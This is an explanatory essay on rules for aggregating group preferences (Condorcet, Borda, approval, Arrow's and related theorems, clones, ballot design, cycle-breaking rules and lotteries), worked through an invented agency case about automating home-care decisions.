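# Choosing a rule for combining stakeholder preferences over proposals: Condorcet, Borda, approval, weighted and deliberative methods

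## One set of preferences, three different winners

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' preferences, votes or judgements into one decision. Two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, founded the subject, and they disagreed about how an electorate should choose among more than two candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951 by asking which voting methods, if any, could meet a short list of reasonable demands, rather than examining methods one at a time. Most of the standard examples are elections, but the theorems don't require the candidates to be people. They also apply to a council choosing among budgets, or to a company using the conflicting opinions of many raters to decide how its chatbot should answer.

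An aggregation rule takes what the voters report and produces a winner, a ranking, a set of winners or a lottery. Two rules can pick different proposals from the same preferences, so whoever chooses the rule may have more influence on the outcome than any voter.

### Home-care hours: an invented case

An agency that allocates hours of home care has to decide how large a role to give an AI system. (The case and its numbers are invented.) Under proposal A, the system decides how many hours an applicant gets, and the applicant can appeal. Under B, the system recommends and a caseworker decides. Under C, the system only sorts the queue. The agency consults 100 people in four groups.

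| Voters | Group | Ranking, best to worst | Proposals they approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Waiting applicants | A, B, C | A |
| 15 | Budget staff | A, C, B | A and C |
| 29 | Current recipients | B, C, A | B and C |
| 20 | Caseworkers | C, B, A | C |

The profile is the full list of rankings, one for each of the 100 voters. A ballot is what a voter hands in. It can contain less information than a ranking does (for example, only a single name), or information that a ranking lacks. On an approval ballot, the voter marks every acceptable proposal without ordering them, but the agency learns which ones each voter finds acceptable, which a ranking doesn't show.

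Three well-known rules now give three winners.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Beats B 51–49, beats C 51–49 | Loses to A, beats C 65–35 | Loses to both | A |
| Borda points | 102 | 114 | 84 | B |
| Approvals | 51 | 29 | 64 | C |

A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other proposal in a head-to-head majority vote. A proposal's Borda score is the number of proposals each voter ranks below it, added up over all voters. B gets two points from each of the 29 recipients and one from each of the 36 applicants and 20 caseworkers, for a total of 58 + 56 = 114.

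The table's arithmetic is correct, and the three rules still pick different winners. A is the first choice of 51 voters and the last choice of the other 49. It wins under pairwise majority because 51 voters prefer it to each alternative, however low the others rank it. In the Borda count, those 49 last places greatly reduce A's score, and B wins because it gains points as a second choice and only the budget staff put it last. C wins on approval because 64 voters find it acceptable, though few rank it first. The approval result is the most fragile because it depends on where voters draw the line between approving and not approving. If the applicants and the caseworkers also approved their second choice, B would win with 85 approvals, even though no rankings had changed.

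Examples like this are easy to construct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate has the most first places, but 13 voters rank that candidate last. The Condorcet winner gets 38 Borda points, while another candidate gets 44. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters from which three standard rules produce complete rankings, each with a different proposal on top. These examples show that rules can disagree, but not how often they do in real votes.

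### Two proposals: May's theorem

Suppose C drops out and the agency must choose between A and B. Three voters can produce eight combinations of votes, and each combination can lead to A, B or a tie, so there are still 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules for a committee of three.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two proposals that meets four conditions. The rule must work for every combination of votes (universal domain). It must not matter who cast which vote (anonymity). If every voter switches sides, the result must switch too (neutrality). If some voters move towards a proposal that was winning or tied, and the rest stay put, that proposal must win (positive responsiveness).

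That is a strong argument for majority rule between two proposals, but only for someone who wants all four conditions, and the agency may not. It could require two thirds of those consulted to agree before a machine may decide a person's care. A would then fail with its 51 votes, and B would stand as the default. This rule deliberately breaks neutrality, as the presumption of innocence does in a jury trial. Or the agency could give each caseworker two votes, which would break anonymity and turn A's 51–49 win into a 69–51 win for B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recommends using the theorem this way, to describe other rules by the condition each one violates.

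### Three or more: Arrow's theorem

A natural way to choose among three proposals is to compare each pair by majority vote. This works in the home-care case, but it can fail to produce a winner. If three voters rank the proposals ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Arrow asked whether some other rule could avoid such cycles and keep what is attractive about majority voting. He considered rules that turn any combination of voters' rankings into one collective ranking, and he set five conditions for them.

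| Condition | In plain words | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every profile the voters might produce | Pairwise majority, where preferences happen to be orderly enough |
| Ordering | The result runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never in a cycle | Pairwise majority, cycles included |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter prefers X to Y, the result puts X above Y | A ranking that ignores the voters entirely |
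| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y | Borda points, and nearly every other familiar way of counting rankings |
| Non-dictatorship | No voter's strict preferences prevail in every profile | One person's ranking |

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five when there are more than two proposals. The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Most social choice theorists now draw the milder conclusion that any rule must give up at least one of the five, and that the useful work is finding out what is lost by giving up each.

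The last column of the table explains why independence is usually the one to go. Few people will defend a dictator, or a ranking that stays the same whatever the voters want. Relaxing the ordering condition looks more promising, but Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 how little one common way of doing so gains. Suppose strict collective preferences must still be transitive (if the group strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it strictly prefers X to Z), while collective ties need not be: X may tie with Y and Y with Z without X tying with Z. Then every rule that meets the other conditions hands some group of voters an individual veto each. (That group may be the whole electorate, in which case any single objector can block a change.)

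Restricting the domain is a reasonable solution when the facts allow it. The best-known restriction is to single-peaked preferences, where the proposals fit on one line and each voter likes them less the further they lie from their favourite. Under that restriction, an odd number of voters never produces a majority cycle. In the home-care case, the obvious line runs from A through B to C, by how much the machine decides. Three of the four groups fit it, but the 15 budget staff do not, because they rank B last. No other line works either, because each proposal is some group's last choice. The profile still has a Condorcet winner, but an agency that fixes its rule in advance cannot count on there being one.

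What does giving up independence mean in practice? Suppose 13 of the 36 waiting applicants change their minds about B and C, and now rank ACB instead of ABC. They still prefer A to B, as they did before, and nobody else changes anything. B loses 13 points and C gains them, so the Borda scores become 102 for A, 101 for B and 97 for C. A has overtaken B although not one voter's opinion of A against B has changed. This is a violation of independence in Arrow's sense, which compares two profiles over the same list of proposals. It is easy to confuse with a different weakness, sensitivity to the list itself, and Arrow arguably confused the two when he illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the poll. (Borda points have that weakness as well: strike C from the original ballots and A beats B by 51 points to 49.)

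Whether such a reversal is a defect is disputed. A result that turns on opinions about C looks arbitrary to anyone who cares only about A and B. Iain McLean adds a practical reason for keeping independence: rules without it are very easy to manipulate. Gerry Mackie, however, objects to the word "irrelevant". In the American presidential election of 2000, opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on the choice between Bush and Gore, but Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and Arrow's condition excludes voters' opinions of him too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), which sets out both positions, describes as surprising how little anyone has said to justify the condition in the decades since Arrow published it. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls the condition "unjustifiably strong" and proposes a modified version, which he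 combines with May's conditions and a weak consistency requirement to escape the impossibility.

Mackie seems to have the stronger argument about the word. A recipient who ranks B first and A last gives the agency information that an applicant who ranks B just below A does not, and on a ranked ballot only C's position conveys it. That information is weak, since a gap of two places may reflect a strong feeling or just a crowded list. In any case, as Conitzer and colleagues explain, a rule that combines rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchs and vetoes only by letting the collective order of two proposals depend partly on preferences about others.

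Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more information than rankings, which are all his framework allows. If voters instead give each proposal a grade such as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", ranking the proposals by their median grade satisfies suitably reworded versions of all five conditions when the number of voters is odd. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. But the grades must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If one person's "acceptable" may be another's "poor", the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. The approval column in the home-care case raises the same concern with only two grades, because the caseworkers, who reject B, may just be grading more strictly than the recipients, who accept C.

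### Honest ballots and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

All of this assumes that voters report their true preferences. The 13 applicants could rank B last without having changed their minds, because B is the proposal most likely to beat their favourite, and A would win. If only twelve of them did this, A and B would tie on 102 points. If the tie-break favoured B, the thirteenth false ballot would then change the winner from B to A.

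Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this problem extends beyond Borda points. If a rule accepts every profile of rankings, always names exactly one winner, and allows at least three different proposals to win under some profile, then it either makes one voter a dictator or is open to manipulation. That is, there is some profile at which a voter gets an outcome they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers ballots of any kind, not only rankings, and under approval voting too a voter may have no ballot that is best whatever the others do.

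The theorem shows only that in at least one profile a voter can gain by lying, though people often take it to prove more. It doesn't establish how often such profiles arise, how much a voter stands to gain, or whether the voter knows enough about everyone else's ballots to see the chance, and rules differ a good deal on these points. The theorem also doesn't apply when its premises fail. With two proposals, nobody has a reason to lie under majority voting. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that when preferences are single-peaked, nobody can gain by lying under a rule that chooses the median voter's favourite. The theorem as stated above doesn't cover rules that can leave a tie or draw lots, though later theorems restrict many of those as well.

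Not every strategic vote is objectionable. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees distinguish voters who back a compromise they prefer to the likely winner, as Nader supporters did when they voted for Gore, from voters who misstate a preference outright. The 13 applicants belong to the second group, since they rank C above B without believing C is better.

### Settling a conflict or estimating an answer

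So far the 100 rankings have represented interests. An applicant may want A because it would shorten the queue, while a recipient may fear what an automated reassessment would do to her hours. Neither preference is a claim that could turn out to be false. The two people want different things, and the agency needs a settlement that the losers can accept as fair.

But the agency could also ask the same people a different kind of question, such as whether A or B would leave fewer urgent cases unassessed after a year. That question has an answer, though nobody knows it yet, and the ballots are evidence about it. A ranking can express a preference or a judgement, and one can't tell from the ballot paper which the voter meant. In the home-care case, it probably expresses some of each.

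The purpose affects who should vote and what makes a rule good. An outside auditor with no stake in home care has a strong claim to vote on the number of missed cases but hardly any claim to vote on who should wait longer. When the aim is a settlement, equal votes have an obvious appeal, and if everyone has the same amount at stake, majority rule between two proposals also minimizes the number of disappointed voters. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that if stakes differ, total welfare is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. When the aim is an estimate, reliability matters rather than stakes.

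In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption of the estimating approach. This assumption is easy to grant for missed cases but harder to grant for the overall choice among A, B and C. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends the more ambitious view that at least some policy votes are attempts to identify the proposal that will best promote the public good. Someone who doubts that applicants, recipients and budget staff share one public good will want to reserve estimation for narrower questions.

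The basic result for those questions is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability, greater than one half, then the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows.

Suppose three caseworkers each have a 60% chance, independently, of being right about which proposal would miss fewer cases. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than any one of them. With 11 such voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

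The weak point is the assumption that voters are independent. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't remove the influences they share. Suppose all the caseworkers have read the same pilot study of the system. Such a study is sound three times in four, and each reader is then right with probability 0.7. It misleads one time in four, and each reader is then right with probability 0.3. Overall, each caseworker is still right 60% of the time, as before. But 101 of them now reach the correct answer only about 75% of the time, because the majority is nearly always right when the study is sound and nearly always wrong when it is not. Adding more caseworkers cannot raise the figure above 75%, but a second pilot study by other people might.

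The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues that the assumptions of voter independence and competence are hardly ever justified together. Treating the shared evidence as given restores independence, since what remains of each voter's error is then their own. But the possible states of the evidence almost always include misleading ones, and given those, voters do worse than a coin toss, so the competence assumption fails. The entry therefore abandons the claim that huge electorates are infallible and keeps the more modest claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones, based on the weaker premise that voters are competent more often than they are misled. In the pilot-study example, accuracy likewise climbs from 60% for one caseworker to 64% for three and then levels off at 75%.

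Condorcet's theorem covers only two options. With three or more, the best rule depends on what the group is trying to estimate. Condorcet also proposed a method, now known as Kemeny's rule, for finding the most likely ranking of all the options. But according to a paper abstract on the research index SciSpace, Borda's points sometimes give a sharper estimate of which single option is best.

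## Drawing up the list of proposals and choosing the ballot

The results in the previous section all assume a fixed list of proposals. In practice, someone writes that list, and under some rules that person can determine the outcome before anyone votes.

Suppose a supporter of A submits a fourth proposal, A', which copies A except that applicants get 30 days to appeal instead of 60. All 100 voters prefer the longer deadline, so they rank A' directly below A. Their rankings of A, B and C relative to each other don't change. The table gives the Borda scores when A' is added, and when a similarly inferior copy of C is added instead.

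| Proposals on the list | A | B | C | The copy | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 102 | 114 | 84 | – | B |
| A, B, C and A' | 202 | 163 | 133 | 102 | A |
| A, B, C and C' | 153 | 179 | 184 | 84 | C |

A gains a point from each of the 100 voters, because they all now rank one more proposal below it. B gains a point only from the 49 who rank it above A, and so above A' as well. That turns B's 12-point lead into a 39-point deficit. Adding the copy of C makes C win in the same way, even though C loses to both A and B head to head. So anyone who can add one proposal to this list can choose which of the three wins under Borda, since B wins if nothing is added. A remains the Condorcet winner whichever copy is added, because it beats A' by 100 to 0 and still beats B and C by 51 to 49.

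Real voters might disagree about which version of A is better, and one copy is then enough only if at least 62 of the 100 prefer the same version. But if a supporter submits 13 copies, the 14 versions of A average 752 points against B's 751, so at least one version beats B however the voters order them. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko proved in *Cloning in Elections* (2014) that, if voters order the copies in a way that favours the proposal, copying can lift any proposal to at least a tie for first place under Borda, unless every voter ranks the same rival above it.

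### Clones

The economist Nicolaus Tideman defined clones in 1987, and *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) restates his definition. Two or more proposals, but not the whole list, are clones if no voter ranks any other proposal between them or tied with one of them. A rule is independent of clones if deleting all but one of them never changes the winner, except that the remaining clone must win if a deleted clone was winning.

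Tideman had used a clone himself at the age of 12, when he stood for class treasurer against a girl called Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. His tactic relied on vote-splitting. Under plurality voting, where each voter names one proposal, a copy takes votes from the original, so a manipulator copies a rival. A manipulator copies a favourite under the Borda count, because there a copy helps the original. The same A' that wins the Borda count for A could make A lose under plurality. A starts with 51 first places, and if A' took between 23 and 28 of them, B would win with 29.

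Approval voting avoids both effects as long as voters approve copies together and may approve as many proposals as they like. A cap on approvals lets duplicates affect the result again. Elkind and colleagues imagine a poll in which each consumer names two cameras. If 60% prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak and the rest rank them in the opposite order, everyone names Nikon and it wins. If the poll instead lists two similar Sony models, the 60% name both of those and Nikon loses.

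Few rules for ranked ballots are independent of clones. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) names three: instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the proposal with the fewest first-place votes. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule differ in the order in which they handle the majorities within a cycle.

The home-care list already contained clones before anyone added A'. All 100 voters rank B and C next to each other, because A is always first or last. That is why B's original Borda victory depended on having C on the list, as the previous section noted. But being clones was not enough reason for the agency to merge them. Voters prefer B to C by 65 to 35, and a caseworker who receives a machine's recommendation is in a different position from one who doesn't. Tideman's definition uses only rankings, and people can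 rank two proposals together because they feel strongly about a third.

### Who may add a proposal

The agency should therefore merge proposals according to their content. A and A' differ only in the appeal deadline, so the agency can merge them and hold a separate vote on the deadline if A wins. Merging is common in participatory budgeting, where organisers develop, merge and filter submissions before residents vote on how a city spends part of its budget. But whoever merges the proposals gains some of the power that the copies would have given to others.

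An entry threshold is more mechanical, but it can exclude proposals with less support. Suppose a proposal needs a certain number of signatures and each person may sign for only one proposal. To stop A's 51 supporters from entering two versions, the agency has to require at least 26 signatures. C has only 20 natural supporters, so it would never reach the ballot. If people may sign for as many proposals as they like, the threshold does little to prevent copying. A cap on the length of the list doesn't solve the problem either. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) report in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* that the city of Tartu limits its budgeting ballot to 25 projects, after finding that fewer choices could raise participation. A list of 25 would still have room for A, B, C and all 13 copies.

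Since none of these devices is reliable alone, the agency should at least publish who may add, merge or reject a proposal, and until when. It can also recount the ballots with each losing proposal removed in turn and report whether the winner changes. Delemazure ran this check on 1,070 Scottish local elections, using only the ballots that ranked every candidate and counting each election as if it filled one seat. Removing a single losing candidate could change the winner in about 32% of the elections under plurality, 16% under Borda, 7% under instant-runoff voting and 2% under Ranked Pairs.

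The effort involved used to limit copying. Elkind and colleagues point out that a campaign may struggle to recruit a second candidate who closely resembles the first, while software agents voting on a joint plan can easily produce minor variations of it. A language model that drafts proposals can produce variants with almost no effort, and without anyone intending to manipulate the vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a model's responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, which it paraphrases, reorders or pads. The number of variants of each answer on the list therefore depends partly on how the output was sampled and filtered. If the agency asked for 16 drafts and got 14 versions of A, it would have the list on which some version of A must win the Borda count.

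Delemazure also examined 2,581 votes in which five people ranked four group statements that a language model had written from their opinions. At least one pair of statements were clones in 36.5% of these votes, compared with 17.3% of randomly generated profiles of the same size. Similar wording probably explains only part of the higher rate, because many of the groups were nearly unanimous, and when everyone gives the same ranking, any two adjacent statements count as clones.

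Exact duplicates are easy to delete, but near-copies are harder to handle because, with four or more proposals, none of the three clone-independent rules guarantees that removing one will leave the result unchanged. In practice, these rules still did better than Borda and plurality. Removing one of two proposals that four of the five people ranked side by side left the result unchanged in 83–85% of cases under Ranked Pairs and instant-runoff voting, and in 71–73% under Borda and plurality. The same weakness, discussed in a later section, appears when developers train reward models on comparisons of generated answers.

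### What each ballot records

Once the list is fixed, the agency has to choose a ballot format. Almost any format is manageable with three proposals, but the differences in difficulty become clear with 24, a realistic number for participatory budgeting.

| Ballot | The voter's task with 24 proposals | What the ballot records |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | Answer 276 questions | A preference on every pair, including any inconsistencies |
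| Full ranking | Put all 24 in order | The order, but not the strength of any preference |
| Truncated ranking | Order a few favourites, say five | The order at the top, and nothing about the order of the other 19 |
| Approval | Mark the acceptable ones | One dividing line, with no order on either side of it |
| Ratings | Grade all 24 | An order with ties, and rough strengths if everyone uses the grades alike |

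Comparing every pair of n proposals takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for three proposals and 45 for ten. A voter with consistent preferences can give the same information in one ranking.

Few people will carefully rank 24 proposals, so organisers often ask for only the top few. They then have to decide how to count the proposals a voter leaves unranked. Suppose the 36 waiting applicants write only "A" and everyone else submits a full ranking. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) describes several ways to award Borda points when rankings are incomplete, and three of them each give a different result in this example.

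| Points from a ballot that names only A | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for A, none for the others | 102 | 78 | 84 | A wins |
| 2 for A, ½ each for B and C | 102 | 96 | 102 | A and C tie |
| 1 for A, none for the others (full ballots give 3, 2 and 1) | 130 | 142 | 148 | C wins |

None of the three picks B, which won when the applicants ranked everything. Gelauff and Goel found much less disagreement in real votes. They applied five Borda variants to the ranked ballots from 31 participatory budgeting elections and compared how each would have divided the money. On a scale where 1 means the same division, every pair of variants scored 0.90 or more. That is reassuring for a budget spread over several projects. But when only one proposal can win, a small difference in points may still change the winner, so the agency should choose its convention before it sees any ballots.

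*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) compared six ballot formats in an online experiment with just over 1,800 people. Each participant was given one format in one of four mock elections, with about 75 people in each combination. The elections had 10 or 20 projects, taken from real budgeting votes. Participants who approved up to a fixed number of projects finished fastest and rated their format highest for expressing their preferences. Those who divided 100 points among the projects most often failed to recall their own vote when tested, and those who ranked projects by value for money took longest. The survey *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) notes that approval voting's lead was not large.

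Yang and colleagues got a different answer when they tested six ballot formats with 180 students in Zurich. Each student voted on the same 24 projects in every format, then said which format a city should use. Ranking five projects was the clear favourite. The students rated ranking and approval among the easiest formats, and ranking and distributing ten points among the best at capturing their preferences.

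Differences between the two designs explain much of the disagreement. The online participants each saw only one format, so they could not compare formats, and those who ranked had to order the whole list rather than five projects. The Zurich design seems better for learning which ballot people would choose, though students voting on a fictional budget are not a typical electorate. Together, the experiments support approval or a short ranking over point systems with many points to distribute.

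Organisers may worry too much about ballot length. In 124 official budgeting ballots, Gelauff and Goel found that voters spent more time on complex ballots but did not abandon them more often, though this is only a correlation because the organisers chose the formats. The format also affected what people asked for. In 17 elections, the same people voted twice, once by approving a limited number of projects and once on a "knapsack" ballot, choosing any set that fitted the budget. In 13 of the 17, the projects they approved were significantly more expensive on average than those on their knapsack ballots. In two, the difference went the other way.

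*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes a general trade-off in which simpler formats take less effort but record coarser preferences. Some preferences don't fit any ballot in the table. For example, a resident may want exactly one new library and care little which of two sites gets it. Ranking or grading the two sites separately can't express that. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) likewise criticizes the main budgeting ballots for implicitly assuming that preferences have a simple structure.

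### Strength of preference

Even a complete ranking omits how much each voter cares. Suppose 100 voters must choose between A and B. The 51 who prefer A would each be 1 unit of well-being better off under A than under B, perhaps through a slightly shorter wait. The other 49 would each be 10 units worse off, perhaps because an automated decision cuts their hours of help. Majority rule picks A, even though total well-being is 439 units lower than under B (51 × 1 − 49 × 10 = −439).

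Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total welfare and the total welfare of what a rule picks from limited information. The worst case covers every set of voter values that could have produced the same ballots, so without restrictions on those values, the ratio has no upper limit. A common restriction is that each voter's values for the proposals are never negative and add up to 1.

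With two proposals, this gives a classical bound of 3 on the distortion of majority rule. At least half of the n voters prefer the winner, and each of them values it at ½ or more, so its total value is at least n/4. The two proposals' totals sum to n, so the loser's is at most 3n/4. A bare majority can come close to this bound. If 51 voters barely prefer A to B and the other 49 value only B, then A wins with a total value of about 25.5 against about 74.5 for B, a ratio of 2.9.

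The guarantee weakens as the list grows. With n voters and m proposals, the plurality winner gets at least n/m first-place votes, each from a voter who values it at 1/m or more. Its total value is therefore at least n/m². No proposal can have a total value above n, so the distortion of plurality voting is at most m², which is 9 for three proposals and 576 for 24.

Organisers can recover some of the missing information by asking each person for more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues discuss models in which each person compares only one pair, so the answers look the same whether everyone is indifferent or the group is evenly split between people with strong opposing views. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these groups apart. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

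Many economists would object to adding up people's units at all. A person's choices can show that she prefers B to A, and even how that gap compares with other gaps in her own preferences, but not the size of her unit. Dividing all 49 opponents' numbers by ten would leave each opponent's choices the same but change the total from −439 to +2. On this view, the total reflects only the analyst's assumption about how one person's unit compares with another's.

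The best reply is that a rough comparison is often enough. In this example, A reduces total welfare whenever each opponent loses more than about 1.04 times what each supporter gains, and we can judge that losing help with washing is worse than waiting another week without measuring either exactly. An agency that allocates care by need makes such comparisons every day, so it could hardly call them impossible when choosing its own procedures. Refusing to compare doesn't make majority rule neutral about welfare either, since equal votes maximize the total only under special assumptions about what people have at stake. Someone can still defend equal votes as a matter of equal standing, and the loss of 439 doesn't refute that. Scaling everyone's values to add up to 1 is also a substantive choice, because it gives a person who faces a minor inconvenience the same total as one who could lose her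 care.

This reply works best when there is outside evidence, such as the hours each person would lose. It is a much weaker argument for adding up self-reported strengths of preference, because a voter who knows that a 10 counts ten times as much as a 1 has a reason to write 10. Quadratic voting, described in the section on weights, is meant to discourage this by making each additional vote cost more than the last.

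## Counting by pairwise majority and settling cycles

Pairwise majority counts each ranking as a set of head-to-head votes, one for each pair of proposals, and does not measure strength of preference.

In the home-care case, A beats both B and C by 51–49 with the votes of the 36 waiting applicants and 15 budget staff. B beats C by 65–35 with the votes of the applicants and the 29 recipients. The margin, or the votes for one side minus the votes for the other, is 2 in each of A's contests and 30 between B and C.

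| Margin of | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +2 | +2 |
| B | −2 | – | +30 |
| C | −2 | −30 | – |

A is the Condorcet winner because its row contains only positive numbers. No other proposal can have such a row, because it would have to beat A.

### Why elect the Condorcet winner?

Suppose the agency adopted B, the Borda winner. At the next meeting someone could move to replace B with A, and 51 of the 100 would vote for the motion. A majority would also vote to replace C with A. Once A is in place, no motion to replace it with B or C can pass. A majority would overturn any choice other than the Condorcet winner if it got the chance.

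The obvious objection is that 49 people rank A last. In the previous section's example, A won by 51 votes to 49 but made the group as a whole much worse off, because the losers had far more at stake. McCune and Wilson (2026) acknowledge in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* that a Condorcet winner can have the lowest total utility of all the candidates, where utility is defined by how close a candidate stands to each voter's own position.

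A defender of A can reply that rankings don't record strength of preference, so the 49 may be close to indifferent. And if the agency picks B for their sake, it has to tell 51 people that they can't have A, even though it was available and a majority preferred it to B.

The reply is sound on stability, because picking B only postpones A if the agency can reopen the question every month. But the power to overturn a decision doesn't make the decision fair, and the reply gives the recipients no reason to accept a cut in their care. An agency worried about this would do better to settle the protections first (a guaranteed human review, say, or a two-thirds requirement) than to hope that a different counting rule will favour the people with most to lose. A's lead is also fragile, since one voter switching from A to B would tie the vote 50–50 and leave no Condorcet winner.

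### When the majorities form a cycle

Now suppose 3 of the 15 budget staff change their ranking from ACB to CAB and nothing else changes.

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 51–49 | 2 |
| B beats C | 65–35 | 30 |
| C beats A | 52–48 | 4 |

The argument from stability now counts against every proposal, because a majority prefers some other proposal to whichever one the agency adopts. The agency therefore needs a further rule. The table lists five that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but differ in how they choose when there isn't.

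| Rule | Procedure | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Elect the proposal whose worst defeat is smallest | Worst defeats are 4 for A, 2 for B and 30 for C, so B wins |
| Ranked Pairs | Accept the majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Accept B over C, then C over A; skip A over B. B wins |
| Schulze | Compare chains of victories between two proposals, where a chain is as strong as its smallest margin | B reaches A through C with strength 4, and A reaches B with strength 2. B also has the stronger chain against C, 30 to 2, and wins |
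| Split Cycle | Discard the smallest majority in each cycle; a proposal with no defeat left wins | Discard A over B. Only B is undefeated |
| Kemeny | Find the ranking that agrees with the most individual judgements about pairs | BCA agrees with 166 of 300, ABC with 164. B wins |

Kemeny's rule counts each voter's ranking as three judgements, one per pair. BCA agrees with the 49 voters who prefer B to A, the 65 who prefer B to C and the 52 who prefer C to A, for a score of 166. The other four rankings score 162 or less.

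All five rules choose B for the same reason. With three proposals there can be only one cycle, and each rule in effect ignores the smallest majority in that cycle, here the 51 who prefer A to B. This is justified because the agency has to overrule some majority, and this one has the fewest people in it. B is also the closest to being the Condorcet winner, since it would need only three new voters who all rank it first, while A would need five and C would need 31.

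Still, the case for B is weak, because the majority that the agency ignores has 51 members and the next smallest has 52. If two of the budget staff had changed their rankings, C would beat A by only 51–49, and A and B would tie under minimax. The change from A to B also violates Arrow's independence condition, because no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

Copeland's rule, which scores each proposal by its victories minus its defeats, does not settle this case, because all three proposals have one victory and one defeat and so tie on zero. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) tested Copeland on 10,000 simulated cycles for each number of proposals, with 75 voters each time. The rule produced a tie in every cycle with three or four proposals, in 87% with five, and in 50% with ten. Four proposals always tie because there are six pairwise contests, and if no proposal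 wins all three of its own, at least two must share the top score of two wins.

Copeland ties less often on real votes, because most of them have a Condorcet winner. In 307 sets of ranked ballots from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) found ties in 2.6% under Copeland and in 6.8% under each of minimax, Schulze and Ranked Pairs. One likely reason is that Copeland can use other contests to separate two proposals that are both unbeaten, whereas minimax gives both a worst defeat of zero. The overall rate of ties is therefore weak evidence of how useful Copeland is for settling cycles, which is all it would be used for here.

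Cycles in public elections look much like the invented example. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Ignoring the smallest majority elects Hutchinson, who also won the official count. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines this election and 15 others without a Condorcet winner. Leaving aside two with ties, it reports that minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze agreed on every one.

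Todd and Volić's entry for a 2021 Minneapolis council election looks odd, though. Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. On those margins all three rules elect Arab, but Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under each. They may have measured each defeat by the number of votes for the winning side, which can rank the defeats differently when many ballots are incomplete. An agency should therefore specify how it measures a majority as well as which rule it uses.

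Todd and Volić propose a new rule, BallotRank, which adapts Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Each proposal passes weight to those that beat it, in proportion to the margins, and keeps some according to its own victories. BallotRank chose the winner that the other rules agreed on in only six of the 16 elections. Todd and Volić regard this as an advantage, because BallotRank uses more of the information in the ballots. That seems true, but it also makes the result harder to explain to someone who lost. In the home-care cycle, BallotRank also picks B.

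With three proposals, minimax is the easiest of these rules to explain and is no worse than the others. With more proposals, it is vulnerable to clones. Suppose a supporter of A replaces B with three versions of it, and the voters split almost equally among the orders B₁B₂B₃, B₂B₃B₁ and B₃B₁B₂. Each version then loses to another version by 32 or more. A's worst defeat is still by 4, so A wins. Ranked Pairs and Schulze still elect a version of B, so they are safer when participants can add proposals.

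### Choosing by lottery

Instead of ignoring a majority, the agency could draw lots, with the chances set so that no proposal has an advantage over the draw. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Against B, the lottery gains 2 votes whenever it produces A and loses 30 whenever it produces C, so its expected margin over B is 2a − 30c. A maximal lottery is one whose expected margin is not negative against any proposal. In this case all three expected margins must be exactly zero:

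- against A: 4c − 2b = 0
- against B: 2a − 30c = 0
- against C: 30b − 4a = 0

So b is twice c and a is 15 times c, which gives probabilities of 15/18 for A, 2/18 for B and 1/18 for C. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty.

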